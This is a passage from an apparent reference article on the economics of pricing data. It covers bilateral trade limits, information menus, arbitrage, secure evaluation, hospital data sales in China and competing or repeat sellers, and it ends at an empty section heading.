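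| Way of trading | Pairs that trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | 50% | 100% |
| Sealed offers | 28% | 84% |
| One final offer by the seller | 25% | 75% |
| Fixed price of 50 | 25% | 75% |
| Broker that maximizes its own profit | 12.5% | 50% |

Sealed offers lose almost half of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the trades they lose are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no unsubsidized procedure does better in this example. They also showed that if all trade had to go through a broker, the broker would offer the seller 50 less than the buyer's limit and charge the buyer 50 more than the seller's limit. The delivery company and the retailer, whose limits are only 40 apart, would then not trade.

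The 84% figure depends on the limits being evenly spread. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best unsubsidized procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and for some distributions barely more than half.

Sealed offers also have many other equilibria. Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1989), in *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, found two infinite families, with gains from trade ranging from the best possible to zero. In one simple kind of equilibrium, the buyer and seller trade at one particular price or not at all. They capture 75% of the possible gains if that price is 50, but only 27% if it is 90. Leininger and colleagues found this discouraging but thought sealed offers might still work if people used straight-line formulas like the ones above, as laboratory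 subjects in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* roughly did.

### When the seller's cost is known

The theorem no longer applies if everyone knows the seller's reservation price. If another copy of a file costs nothing to make and the seller has no other reason to refuse, that price is zero. Every buyer who has a use for the file can then get it for free, and the trade itself needs no subsidy, but the seller earns nothing toward the cost of collecting the data.

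If buyers' limits were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a seller with no costs that could choose its price would charge 50, as in Myerson's auction. Half of the buyers would then go without, and a quarter of the possible gains would be lost. Hidden limits on both sides are therefore only one reason worthwhile data sales fail. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model in which the seller has no costs and only the buyer has a private type.

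Efficient trade is also possible if the two ranges don't overlap. If every seller's limit is below 40 and every buyer's is above 50, both sides will always accept a fixed price of 45. Such a gap may be common for data that is cheap to share and valuable to use.

Gaps within the ranges can also make fully efficient trade possible. In an example adapted from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's limit is either 10 or 40 and the buyer's is either 0 or 30. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's limit is 10 and the buyer's is 30, and a fixed price of 20 achieves it. If there is even a small chance of every value in between, no procedure is fully efficient, though a price of 20 would still miss very few worthwhile trades.

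D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but traders who know their own limits may expect to lose by taking part. That is less of a problem if they sign up before they learn their limits. With limits spread evenly from 0 to 100, the mediator could charge each side a joining fee of 8.33, and the two fees would cover its average subsidy of 16.7. Each side would expect to gain 16.7 from trading, half of which it would keep after the fee. A buyer who already knew its limit was 20 would expect to gain only 2 and would refuse to pay. A data subscription could work this way for a company that will need many files but doesn't yet know which ones.

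Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much they have already spent. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) instead lets people value an object more as they become richer, and finds that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly. This effect of wealth probably matters more for individuals selling their own records than for large companies.

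### What a seller gives up

Selling a copy of the data can be expensive even though making one is free. The delivery company's limit of 30 might consist of 5 in compensation to the people in the file, 10 for legal risk and 15 in lost sales. A 2% chance of a $500,000 penalty would account for the 10. The 15 could arise because one of the retailer's competitors would lower its offer by that much if it no longer had exclusive access to the data.

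Selling the same file to a university for traffic research might not reduce what the competitor would pay. If so, the seller's reservation price for the university would be only 15. A data seller's reservation price therefore depends on the buyer as well as the file, and evidence about one sale may be of little use in estimating the reservation price in the next.

The seller may not know its own reservation price, because the cost of a sale depends on what the buyer plans to do. Suppose some retailers would use the shipping records to start their own delivery services. The more a retailer could earn this way, the more it would pay for the records, and the more business the seller would lose.

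Suppose buyers' limits are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each sale costs the seller 60% of what the file is worth to the buyer. Every sale would create a gain, and the average cost across all buyers is 30. But if the seller charges 40, only buyers with limits above 40 accept. Their limits average 70, so each sale costs the seller 42 on average, and it loses money. It must charge at least 43 to break even, which excludes every buyer with a lower limit. If the seller's cost were 90% of the file's value to the buyer, the lowest break-even price would be about 82, and more than four fifths of worthwhile sales would not happen.

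Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependent Bilateral Trade*, study the general problem. In their model, each side has private information that may affect the object's value to the other. Each side should therefore ask what it would learn from the other's acceptance. When these effects are all linear, as in the example, a posted price still guarantees a fixed share of the maximum welfare, where welfare is the expected value of the object to whoever ends up with it.

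Without such a restriction, there are cases in which no procedure can guarantee any fixed share. Dobzinski and colleagues prove this for a buyer that knows its own value and a seller that knows only part of what determines its own value. They also find that a seller with no useful information can trade more successfully when the buyer knows less too, because the buyer's acceptance then reveals less.

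A data license can reduce the problem by banning uses that compete with the seller. The seller's costs then depend less on the buyer's secret plans, if the seller can detect violations.

### A price range based on lost exclusivity

*Data as Commodity*, the current version of Casaburi and colleagues' paper on competing bettors, derives the seller's limit from the competition that a sale would create. Each player pays 1 to bet on a coin toss, and those who guess correctly share the pot. Everyone has the same short record of past tosses, but one player also has a longer record and can sell part of it to a competitor.

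The seller's minimum price is the amount by which the sale reduces her expected winnings, and the buyer's maximum price is the amount by which the sale raises the buyer's expected winnings. The table applies these definitions to a game with five players. The public record suggests a 50% chance of heads, and the part for sale would lead the buyer to estimate 25%.

| Seller's own estimate of heads | Minimum price | Maximum price |
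|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.289 | 0.297 |
| 40% | 0.219 | 0.016 |
| 55% | −0.195 | 0.078 |
| 60% | −0.219 | −0.016 |

At 25%, both informed players bet on tails and share the pot when they win. The buyer gains slightly more than the seller loses, so they can agree on a price.

At 40%, the seller also bets on tails but is less confident of winning. After a sale, she and the buyer would each expect to lose about 0.03 to the three uninformed players, so no price would compensate her for losing exclusivity. Casaburi and colleagues find that the same sale becomes possible with 12 or more players, because there are more uninformed players to win money from.

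At 55%, the seller bets on heads while the buyer bets on tails, so they never share a pot. The seller's expected winnings rise from 0.094 to 0.289 even if she gives the data away. At 60%, the data misleads the buyer so badly that the seller would have to pay the buyer to take it, but she would still profit.

The buyer's estimate can be this wrong because the seller chooses which part of her record to sell. She can pick a stretch with unusually few heads, and the buyer doesn't suspect this.

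The seller's beliefs determine both ends of the price range, so the maximum price isn't really the buyer's reservation price. A buyer who trusted the data would think it was worth 0.297 in every row of the table. If the seller's estimate were 55% and the price were 0.2, the buyer would think it had found a bargain, while the seller would expect the buyer to overpay by more than 0.1. The buyer hasn't seen the data before the purchase, so it couldn't calculate either figure.

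The model therefore helps explain why a seller might want 0.289 or nothing at all, but not how two sides bargain when each hides its reservation price. The uninformed players also don't know that anyone has better data, so they never change how they bet. Casaburi and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption so that buyers take the seller's choice of data into account. Since the players only win money from each other, a sale in this game never creates value for the group.

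### Where would the common prior come from?

The sealed-offer formulas work only if both sides know that reservation prices are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Peng and colleagues similarly assume that buyer and seller share the same beliefs about how useful the data is and that the seller knows the distribution of buyer types. They take the assumption of shared beliefs from earlier models, not from market records.

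Past sales could help estimate such a distribution, but most prices for training data are secret. Even if they were published, prices alone would not be enough. In the sealed-offer equilibrium, every price falls between 25 and 75, even though limits run from 0 to 100. The sellers who trade have an average limit of 25 and the buyers who trade an average of 75, compared with 50 for all sellers and all buyers. To work back from prices to limits, an observer would also need to know which equilibrium the traders were in and how many negotiations had failed.

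A platform could also learn by experiment. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral Trade*, call it "unrealistic" to assume that a market's designer knows the distributions of reservation prices. Their platform meets a new buyer and seller in each round and posts one price to both. They compare the platform's results with those of the best fixed price, which it could have chosen if it had known the distributions.

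If the platform sees both limits after each round, its average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. If it sees only whether each side accepted, the shortfall shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds instead of four times as many. This slower rate also requires that the two limits be independent and not cluster at particular values. If many limits cluster around one value, a single price might complete trades that every nearby price misses, and the platform could search indefinitely without finding it.

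For data, the seller's and buyer's limits are probably not independent. Detailed medical records, for example, are both riskier to release and more useful than a rough summary, so the two limits tend to rise together. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that when the limits are not independent, a platform that sees only acceptances and refusals may never learn the best price. It can do better if it can charge the buyer more than it pays the seller. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a broker that learns these two prices to maximize its own profit. Even a broker that knew the distributions would capture only half of the possible gains in the earlier example, so better learning doesn't necessarily lead to more trade.

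These methods need many pairs of buyers and sellers whose reservation prices come from the same distribution. A platform that sells thousands of similar location histories might have enough, but the owner of a unique archive would not.

Some procedures need less information. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that if the median seller's reservation price is below the median buyer's, a suitable fixed price preserves at least half of the gains from trade. To set this price, the platform needs to know roughly where the medians are, and the traders don't need any beliefs about each other.

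Another option is to choose one side at random and let it make a single final offer. According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026), this always captures at least half of the gains from the best unsubsidized procedure and at least 37% of all possible gains. The platform doesn't need to know the distributions. By contrast, a platform that asks traders for their limits and makes honesty their best choice cannot guarantee any fixed share of the gains without that knowledge.

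However, the side that makes the offer still needs accurate beliefs about the other side's limit to choose a good price.

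## Pricing data whose value is uncertain before purchase

Traders in the sealed-offer game know their own price limits and hide them, but in many data sales, one or both sides don't know what the data is worth to the buyer. Pricing models often treat three forms of this uncertainty as one.

The seller may know more about the data's quality, and the buyer may know more about its use. For example, a delivery company selling shipping records to a retailer may know that a third of them have wrong dates, without the retailer knowing. Only the retailer may know what each percentage point of forecasting error costs it. Neither may know how much the records will improve the retailer's forecast until someone trains a model on them.

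When only the seller knows the data's quality, good data can disappear from the market. When only the buyer knows how the data will be used, the seller has a reason to offer several versions at different prices. When neither side knows the data's value, they need a way to measure it before the sale. All three problems can occur in one sale.

### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in which buyers who inspect information no longer need to buy it. This applies even to a single fact. Suppose a retailer must choose between two warehouse sites. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, and each is equally likely to be right. A guess is worth 50 on average, so knowing the right site is worth another 50. If a consultant names the site before being paid, the retailer has no reason to pay. If the retailer pays first, the consultant can name a site at random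 and keep the money.

Repeated dealings can weaken the paradox. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) gives the example of an advertiser that pays only when an advertisement leads to a sale or some other result. Over many campaigns, the advertiser can work out how good the data behind them was, but a company buying a single archive has no such history to judge from.

### When good files leave the market

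Suppose a file is worth 100 to a buyer if it is accurate and 20 if it isn't. The owner of an accurate file will accept no less than 70, and the owner of an inaccurate one no less than 10. If half of all files are accurate, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 60. The owners of accurate files refuse, so buyers come to expect inaccurate files and pay at most 20. This is called adverse selection, and it loses the gain of 30 that selling each accurate file would have produced. If at least five eighths of the files were accurate, the average value would be 70 or more and every file could sell.

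The result depends on the owner of the better file having a higher minimum price. That makes sense for used cars, because someone who sells a good car loses the use of it, but someone who sells a copy of a dataset still has the original. If neither owner loses anything by selling, both accept 60 and the accurate files stay on the market. For data that already exists, adverse selection therefore requires owners of better data to lose more by sharing it, perhaps because it helps a competitor more or reveals more about the people in it.

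When buyers can't check accuracy before purchase, an accurate file may sell for the same price as an inaccurate one. If the accurate file also costs more to collect, sellers have no financial reason to collect it.

### A menu of partial information

In another case, buyers can trust the seller's description of the data, but the seller doesn't know what buyers already believe. The standard model is Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *The Design and Price of Information* (2018), which Bergemann and Bonatti summarize in their survey. The buyer in this model is a lender deciding whether to grant a loan. The lender has a private belief about how likely the borrower is to repay, and the seller knows only how such beliefs are distributed among lenders.

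The seller posts a menu of tests, each with a price and known error rates. The lender buys one, sees the result and makes its decision. The price can't depend on the result or the decision.

A test is worth however much it raises the lender's expected payoff, so a test that can't change the lender's decision is worth nothing. *How to Sell Information Optimally* (Cai and Velegkas, 2020) gives the example of a test that is right 70% of the time. It has no value to a buyer who is already more than 70% sure, because that buyer would make the same decision whatever the result.

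An example calculated for this reference shows why a menu can earn more than a single product. A right decision is worth 100 to a lender and a wrong one is worth nothing. The cautious half of the lenders think the borrower has a 40% chance of repaying and would refuse the loan without more information. The optimistic half think the chance is 80% and would lend.

| Product | Worth to a cautious lender | Worth to an optimistic lender |
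|---|---|---|
| Full report, always right | 40 | 20 |
| Partial report that flags half of defaulters and nobody else | 10 | 10 |
| Noisy report, right 85% of the time for every borrower | 25 | 5 |

The 10 for a cautious lender comes from the 10 extra correct decisions the partial report allows per 100 borrowers. Of those 100, 40 would repay. Without the report, the lender refuses everyone and is right 60 times. The report flags 30 of the 60 defaulters, so the lender refuses those 30 and lends to the other 70, of whom 40 repay. It is then right 70 times, on 30 refusals and 40 loans.

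If the seller offers only the full report, it earns an average of 20 per lender, either by charging 40 and selling to half of the lenders or by charging 20 and selling to all of them. If it offers the full report at 40 and the partial report at 10, cautious lenders have no reason to switch to the partial report, but optimistic lenders buy it, which raises the average to 25.

A more thorough partial report would earn the seller less. If it flagged 60% of defaulters, optimistic lenders would pay 12 for it, but it would be worth 16 to cautious lenders. To keep cautious lenders buying the full report, the seller would have to cut the full report's price to 36, and average revenue would fall to 24.

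The noisy report would be a worse addition to the menu, because cautious lenders value it much more than optimistic ones do. Bergemann and Bonatti report that the seller should degrade information by leaving out some of what it knows, and that adding unbiased noise is never the best way to do so. They compare leaving information out with a product from the credit bureau Equifax that tracks new debts and missed payments between a loan's approval and its closing date. Its three versions differ only in how many kinds of warning the lender receives.

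The comparison is only partly successful, because a seller in the model never needs more than two versions when there are two possible states and two possible decisions. Equifax's third version might make sense if lenders can do more than accept or refuse, for instance by changing the interest rate. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2022) proves that the number of versions needed in the best menu can grow at least in proportion to the number of possible decisions.

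They also show that a seller who offers only the full report earns at least half of the maximum revenue when there are two states and two decisions. With m decisions, the seller's share can fall roughly in proportion to 1/m. But sometimes offering only the full report is best, such as when beliefs are spread symmetrically around 50%. If half of the lenders put the chance of repayment at 20% and half at 80%, the full report is worth 20 to each of them, and a single price of 20 captures all of that value.

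Several papers make different assumptions about who knows what. In *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally* (2025), the buyer privately knows its payoff from each decision. *Selling Information* (2018) finds that, when buyers have their own private sources, the best menu contains more informative products if those sources are better. In *Selling Information to a Competitor* (2025), each improvement in the buyer's decisions also takes business from the seller, so the seller either withholds its information or sells one-sided tests like the partial report above.

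These models assume that a buyer knows a test's error rates before paying for the test. Those rates are often the hardest thing for a company to find out when it is choosing between unfamiliar datasets.

### Buyers who combine cheap products

The menu above assumes that each lender buys only one product. Suppose the partial report checks a fresh random half of defaulters each time, so that two copies flag three quarters of defaulters on average. The pair is worth 25 to a cautious lender and costs 20, leaving a gain of 5. The full report at 40 leaves no gain, so cautious lenders buy two partial reports instead. The seller's average earnings fall from 25 to 15, less than it would earn by selling the full report alone.

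*Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies how to design menus that withstand this kind of combining, which the paper calls arbitrage. In one example, a seller adds random noise to a sales forecast and charges $500 for a version with a noise variance of 1 and $200 for a version with a variance of 2. A buyer can purchase two independent copies of the cheaper version for $400 and average them, which reduces the variance to 1.

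Earlier rules for preventing arbitrage dealt with buyers who rebuild an expensive product exactly from cheaper ones. Under such a rule for noisy models, a product may not cost more than two others together if its precision equals their combined precision. Wu and colleagues point out that this isn't enough when a buyer uses data to make a decision. At those prices, the cautious lender prefers two partial reports to the full report, even though the two can't reproduce it and still miss a quarter of defaulters. They therefore require that no bundle, including one made of repeated copies, leave any kind of buyer better off than the product intended for that buyer.

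In the lending example, the seller can meet this requirement by cutting the price of the full report to 35. Cautious lenders then gain 5 from buying it, the same as from buying two partial reports, and the seller earns an average of 22.5. The menu still earns more than a single product, but the difference is half what it was before.

The seller could also flag the same defaulters in every copy, so that a second copy adds nothing. Wu and colleagues instead assume that each purchase gives an independent result, because a buyer can open several accounts. Even without randomness, different products can complement each other. In another of their examples, with four possible states, one product reveals whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and another reveals whether it is odd or even. Together they reveal the exact state for 0.158, while a single product that reveals it costs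 0.193.

A seller that offers only complete information avoids the problem, but gives up the extra revenue from a menu. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best arbitrage-free menu has the same computational limit as pricing several datasets for buyers with limited budgets. But they give a workable method for a small, fixed number of buyer types and decisions, which they tested on synthetic trading scenarios. The method also requires the seller to know how common each buyer type is and what each decision is worth to that type.

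### Samples, secure computation and forgetting

A free sample lets the buyer check formatting, missing fields and obvious errors. The buyer can judge the whole file from it only if the sample is fair, so someone other than the seller has to choose it. It also has to be large enough to contain what the buyer needs. If a disease appears in one of every 1,000 scans, a random sample of 100 scans will contain no case about 90% of the time. A buyer who finds no case in the sample therefore learns little about whether the collection has a hundred cases or none. A larger sample reveals more but gives away more of the product.

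Peng and colleagues describe the alternatives as a choice between privacy and reliability. A seller can measure how useful its data is for the buyer's task and report the result, but it can exaggerate. It can show the buyer the data, but the buyer then has little reason to pay for it, a problem known as Arrow's paradox. A trusted third party could measure the data's usefulness, if the two sides can find one.

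Peng and colleagues propose secure multi-party computation, which lets two companies calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Each company splits each of its numbers into random-looking shares that add up to the original. The companies compute on the shares and combine them only at the end. In one example, Instagram has a list of users interested in photography, and Amazon wants to advertise cameras to its own customers. The two companies can learn how many people are on both lists without exchanging the lists.

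A basic version of this method still lets the seller cheat in two ways. The seller can add a number to its share of the result, which raises the final score by that amount, or use a better file in the test than the one it is selling. Peng and colleagues prevent the first with built-in checks on the computation. For the second, they verify the test data with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes when the file does. Checking every record takes time proportional to the file's size, so they also offer a faster check based on random sampling.

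The buyer and seller must agree on the measure in advance, and the buyer needs test data that resembles its real task. Peng and colleagues assume the buyer is honest during the evaluation, which matters because the results can leak data. If Amazon submitted a list with only one customer, the size of the overlap would reveal whether that person was on Instagram's list. A platform would have to set a minimum size for such tests and limit how often they are run.

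Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest letting the buyer inspect all the data and then forget it. A person can't prove they have forgotten something, but a software agent might be able to. The agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner and can prove which program it is running. If the agent decides not to buy, the program deletes what it saw. The agent can look for qualities that nobody specified beforehand, which a test that produces one agreed score can't do. The buyer has to trust the agent's judgment, and the seller has to trust the hardware. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that researchers have broken the protection of such environments by observing things like timing and memory use.

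### Who gains from knowing the value before the sale

Peng and colleagues also analyze how a reliable measurement changes the price in their model of shared beliefs and a private buyer type. They prove that if both sides learn how useful the data is before the seller sets its price, the seller earns more when the data is better than expected. When the data is worse than expected, the price falls and the buyer does better, under some technical conditions on how buyers' values are distributed.

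These results depend on how the measurement turns out, so they don't show whether either side gains on average. In an example calculated for this reference, a file is equally likely to improve a forecast by 4 points or by 16. Each point is worth between 0 and 10 to the buyer, with every value in that range equally likely, and the sale costs the seller nothing.

| Who learns the improvement | Price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
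|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Both, before the price is set | 20 or 80 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Only the buyer, after the seller has set 50 | 50 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Only the buyer, and the seller expected this | 80 | 20 | 10 |

When both sides learn the improvement, the price rises to 80 for the better file and falls to 20 for the worse one. The seller gains as much from the higher price as it loses from the lower one, and the reverse is true for the buyer. But the measurement protects the buyer from a bad purchase. Without it, a buyer who values a point at 6 pays 50 for a file worth either 24 or 96. A small company that couldn't afford the loss might not buy, so Peng and colleagues expect measurement to encourage cautious buyers.

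If the sale costs the seller something, both sides gain on average from learning the improvement first. With a reservation price of 30, the seller's average gain rises from 12.25 to about 13.5, and the buyer's rises from about 6.1 to 6.8. The measurement prevents some sales that cost the seller more than the file is worth to the buyer, and allows some sales of the better file that would otherwise have failed. Demonstrations helped the seller for a similar reason in *Bargaining over Data*, where the seller could take a file elsewhere if it was worth little to one buyer.

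Peng and colleagues also prove that a buyer can't lose from a measurement made after the price is fixed, because it can decline to buy a bad file. This assumes that the price stays the same. A seller that expects the buyer to learn the file's quality will charge 80 in this example, since only buyers of the better file will pay much anyway. Both sides then do worse than if nobody had measured the file. A marketplace that adds a testing tool for buyers shouldn't assume that its sellers will keep their prices the same.

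### Judging medical data by the hospital

In practice, buyers who can't judge a dataset's value before purchase may rely on the seller's reputation. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, studied sales of sensitive data in China, especially hospital data for training medical AI. They found that buyers "price the dataset by pricing the seller", using a hospital's official rank as a guide to the quality of its data.

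Buyers relied on rank because they expected high-ranking hospitals to have better equipment, more consistent scanning procedures, more complete records and, above all, more rare cases, which are hard to assemble from many ordinary hospitals. Start-ups often spent a long time trying to persuade a department head at one top hospital, and if that failed, they looked for another top hospital instead of buying from several lower-ranked ones. Buyers asked for samples but usually still relied mainly on rank. Many also bought a small dataset first, then bought more after testing it.

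Zhang and Zhu argue that the hospitals often don't know what their data is worth to a particular buyer either, so this isn't a standard case of adverse selection. A hospital's rank can reduce this shared uncertainty if it predicts what the data contains. But relying on rank makes it hard for a county hospital with an unusually good collection to get paid for it.

The evidence for these habits comes from fieldwork between 2022 and 2025. One author worked full-time for four months at a research institute affiliated with the Shanghai Data Exchange, advised two AI start-ups and carried out more than 30 interviews with buyers, intermediaries, exchange staff and data holders. This fieldwork is good evidence of how some buyers choose, but it doesn't establish how much more buyers pay for data from a top hospital, or whether that data is better. The author found many interviewees through personal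 connections, only one of the start-ups dealt in medical data, and completed sales of sensitive data were scarce.

To quantify these preferences, Zhang and Zhu asked the language model DeepSeek to play the buyers and sellers. As a buyer, it chose one of two datasets or neither in each of 24 rounds. It clearly preferred higher-ranked hospitals. But the study defines the top rank as a national center for complex and rare cases, so this preference is weak evidence of what real companies would pay.

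DeepSeek's answers as a seller conflict with the fieldwork. In interviews, top hospitals wanted more money for their data because they had more to lose from a scandal and more internal approvals to obtain. In DeepSeek's answers, a hospital's rank had no detectable effect on the price it would accept. Zhang and Zhu left rank out of the sellers' price limits in their simulation.

In that simulation, hospitals and AI companies are placed on a map of China and trade with each other. Higher-ranked hospitals receive higher prices partly by assumption, because the price formula assigns them both more bargaining power and a higher value to buyers. Zhang and Zhu compare the simulation with the Chinese market, where trade is known to be concentrated on the coast and only a small share passes through official exchanges. The simulated share is 3.58%, within the 2% to 5% range of outside estimates. Neither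 comparison tests whether buyers pay more for a hospital's rank.

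## Competing sellers, repeated sales and resale

Most of the models so far have a single seller who makes a single sale. A real data owner may have competitors, can sell another copy next year, and may have customers who resell the data. These possibilities can change the predicted price a great deal, and in some cases no stable price exists.

### Two sellers who keep changing their prices

With two sellers, each one's best price depends on the other's, and there may be no pair of prices that neither wants to change. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues show this in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* using an example with many poor buyers and one rich one. As in their model of a single marketplace, buyers can buy part of a dataset, and they start with the data that offers the most value per dollar.

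Suppose ten poor buyers each have a budget of 1 and one rich buyer has a budget of 10. The poor buyers value dataset A ten times as much as dataset B, so they buy B first whenever A costs more than ten times as much as B. The rich buyer values A at 10 and has no use for B.

| Move | Price of A | Price of B | A's owner earns | B's owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | 10 | 0.99 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
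| A's owner undercuts | 9.8 | 0.99 | 19.8 | 0 |
| B's owner undercuts | 9.8 | 0.97 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| After many more cuts | 5 | 0.49 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| A's owner raises its price | 10 | 0.49 | 15.1 | 4.9 |
| B's owner follows | 10 | 0.99 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

At a price of 9.8, A costs slightly less than ten times as much as B, so the poor buyers spend everything they have on A. B's owner then cuts its price slightly to win them back. The two owners keep undercutting each other until B costs about 0.5. At that point, A's owner would earn 14.8 by undercutting again, but 15.1 by charging the rich buyer 10 and taking whatever money the poor buyers have left. Once A costs 10, B's owner can double its price without losing any buyers, and the price cuts start again.

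This problem doesn't arise for ordinary goods under the same assumptions about buyers. Prices at which demand equals supply are stable even if a few sellers set them, because a seller that has sold all its stock gains nothing by undercutting the others. A data seller never runs out of copies, so it can always profit from taking another seller's customers.

Sellers might not bother to change their prices for a small gain. Game theorists allow for this with a c-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can multiply its revenue by more than c by changing its own strategy. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues adjust the numbers in their example to make it as unstable as they can. When there are very many poor buyers, one of the two sellers can raise its revenue by more than 36.3% whatever the two prices are, so even a 1.363-approximate equilibrium doesn't exist.

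The table assumes that each seller reacts only to the other's current price. Sellers who looked further ahead might avoid starting a price war, so real prices might not cycle.

### Charging more for later records

A seller can compete for poor buyers without giving up income from a rich one by splitting its dataset into parts with different prices. In an example from Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, a seller offers 400,000 rows at $5 per million rows and the other 600,000 at $8 per million. Buyers take the cheaper rows first, so the price per row rises as they buy more, a pattern called convex pricing.

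Convex pricing doesn't guarantee an exact equilibrium either. Suppose two buyers have budgets of 1 and 3, and each values the two datasets on sale equally. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that whatever price schedule one seller chooses, the other can choose one that earns more than 2. The buyers have only 4 to spend in total, so at least one seller always earns 2 or less and could earn more by changing its schedule.

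They do prove the weaker result that there are convex schedules from which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a uniform price. The proof replaces the split dataset with a lottery. The seller above would charge $5 per million for all of its rows with probability 40%, and $8 per million with probability 60%. A fixed-point theorem shows that the sellers can choose the sizes of the parts so that no uniform price beats this lottery on average. The split dataset always earns at least half as much as the lottery, so a uniform price can earn at most twice as much as the split dataset.

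The guarantee doesn't cover a switch to a different convex schedule. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues argue that sellers would struggle to make such a switch because finding the best schedule is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. But a seller can break the equilibrium by switching to any schedule that is better for it than its current one.

In simulations by Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, data prices were much more stable than in their theory. The researchers divided news headlines among 5 to 25 sellers, and 5 to 20 buyers used the headlines to predict stock prices. In each round, every seller moved its price schedule a tenth of the way toward a good response to the others' schedules. The sellers' prices settled within 137 rounds in every run, and by then no seller could gain by switching to a uniform price. The researchers call these outcomes exact equilibria, though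 only with respect to uniform prices.

However, the simulations left out the conditions that can keep prices from settling in the theory. Every buyer had the same budget, whereas both counterexamples depend on a rich buyer. There were always at least five sellers, and dividing the headlines among them at random made their datasets similar. The results suggest that prices can settle in a fairly even market, but they do not show that prices would settle when two archives compete for one very large customer.

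Sellers in this model know every buyer's budget and how much each buyer values each dataset. Suppose A's owner wrongly believes that the rich buyer's budget is 5. A's owner then never charges more than 5, B's owner has to charge less than 0.5, and the price war takes place at about half the earlier prices. The rich buyer buys the whole dataset each time, as a buyer with a budget of 5 would, so A's owner never discovers the mistake.

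### A seller who competes with its own future sales

A data owner with no rivals still has to worry about the copies it will want to sell later. In *Data sales and data dilution*, Liu and colleagues model a monopolist that sells data to manufacturers, who use it to cut their costs. A manufacturer profits from the data only if its direct competitor doesn't have it, so the data is worth less to each buyer as more of them get it. For data of a given quality, the value per period is

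a − b × n,

where n is the number of firms that have the data and b measures how much each additional one reduces its value.

Take 100 firms, with a = 10 and b = 0.1. The data is worth almost 10 a year to a firm that has it alone and nothing once all 100 have it. If the seller can promise never to exceed n copies, it chooses n to maximize

n × (a − b × n).

The derivative, a − 2b × n, is zero at

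n* = a / 2b,

which is 50 firms, each willing to pay 5 a year. With a discount factor of 0.96 per year, permanent access is worth 5/0.04 = 125, so the seller collects 6,250 at the start.

A year later, 50 firms still lack the data. If the seller supplies 25 of them, the data will be worth 2.5 a year, and each new buyer will pay up to 62.5 for it. The seller will earn another 1,562.5, while the first 50 firms, which have already paid, will bear the loss. Those firms can expect the later sale, so they won't pay 125 at the start.

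Liu and colleagues work out what happens when everyone expects these later sales. If β is the discount factor, the seller supplies a constant fraction 1 − δ of the remaining firms each year, where

δ = (1 − √(1 − β)) / β.

At β = 0.96 the fraction is one sixth. About 17 firms buy in the first year at a price of 41.7, a fifth of what they would pay if they trusted the seller not to sell to anyone else. The price then drops by a sixth every year, and eventually nearly all 100 firms have the data. The present value of these sales is 2,083, a third of what the seller could earn by keeping a promise to stop at 50 firms.

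The seller would do even worse if it could return to its customers more often. With a new round of sales every quarter and the same annual interest rate, its share of the 6,250 would fall from 33% to about 18%.

The economist Ronald Coase described a similar problem in 1972 for sellers of durable goods. In the standard version, the keenest buyers purchase first, and the seller then cuts its price to reach the others. Data adds a second problem, because a later sale can also reduce the value of the data earlier buyers own. All 100 firms in the example are alike, so only this second problem arises.

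The severity of the problem depends on what buyers do with the data. Liu and colleagues point out that a weather forecast, unlike a trading signal, still helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella when everyone else has the same forecast. When b is close to zero, the seller has little need for a promise.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a contract that limits the number of copies could fail. First, the seller can rename the dataset, recombine its columns or add a little noise, which makes it hard to prove that the seller has sold the same data again. Second, if a violation harms many buyers, each may wait for another to sue. The second reason doesn't apply to a buyer with an exclusive license, who bears the whole loss and so has a good reason to sue.

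### Why subscriptions help

Suppose the seller instead charges for one year of access at a time. If it signs up 75 firms instead of 50, the data is worth only 2.5 to each of them that year, and its income falls from 250 to 187.5. Because all its customers are still paying, extra copies lower what the seller collects from every one of them. It therefore chooses 50 every year without having promised to, and over time earns the same 6,250.

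Subscriptions work only if customers can see how many others have subscribed and lose the benefit of the data when they stop paying. A company that cancels its subscription to a list of sales contacts, for example, can keep using most of the contacts it has already downloaded. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues allow old data to stay useful for a while. Subscriptions in that version fully solve the problem only if the old data is worthless by the next period.

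Subscriptions also bring in money slowly and cost something to set up. Liu and colleagues therefore expect sellers to choose one-time sales if they need cash soon, have few potential customers or own data that quickly goes out of date. Subscriptions may also benefit buyers who want good data, since a seller that expects to earn more has a stronger reason to invest in quality.

### Evidence from Datarade

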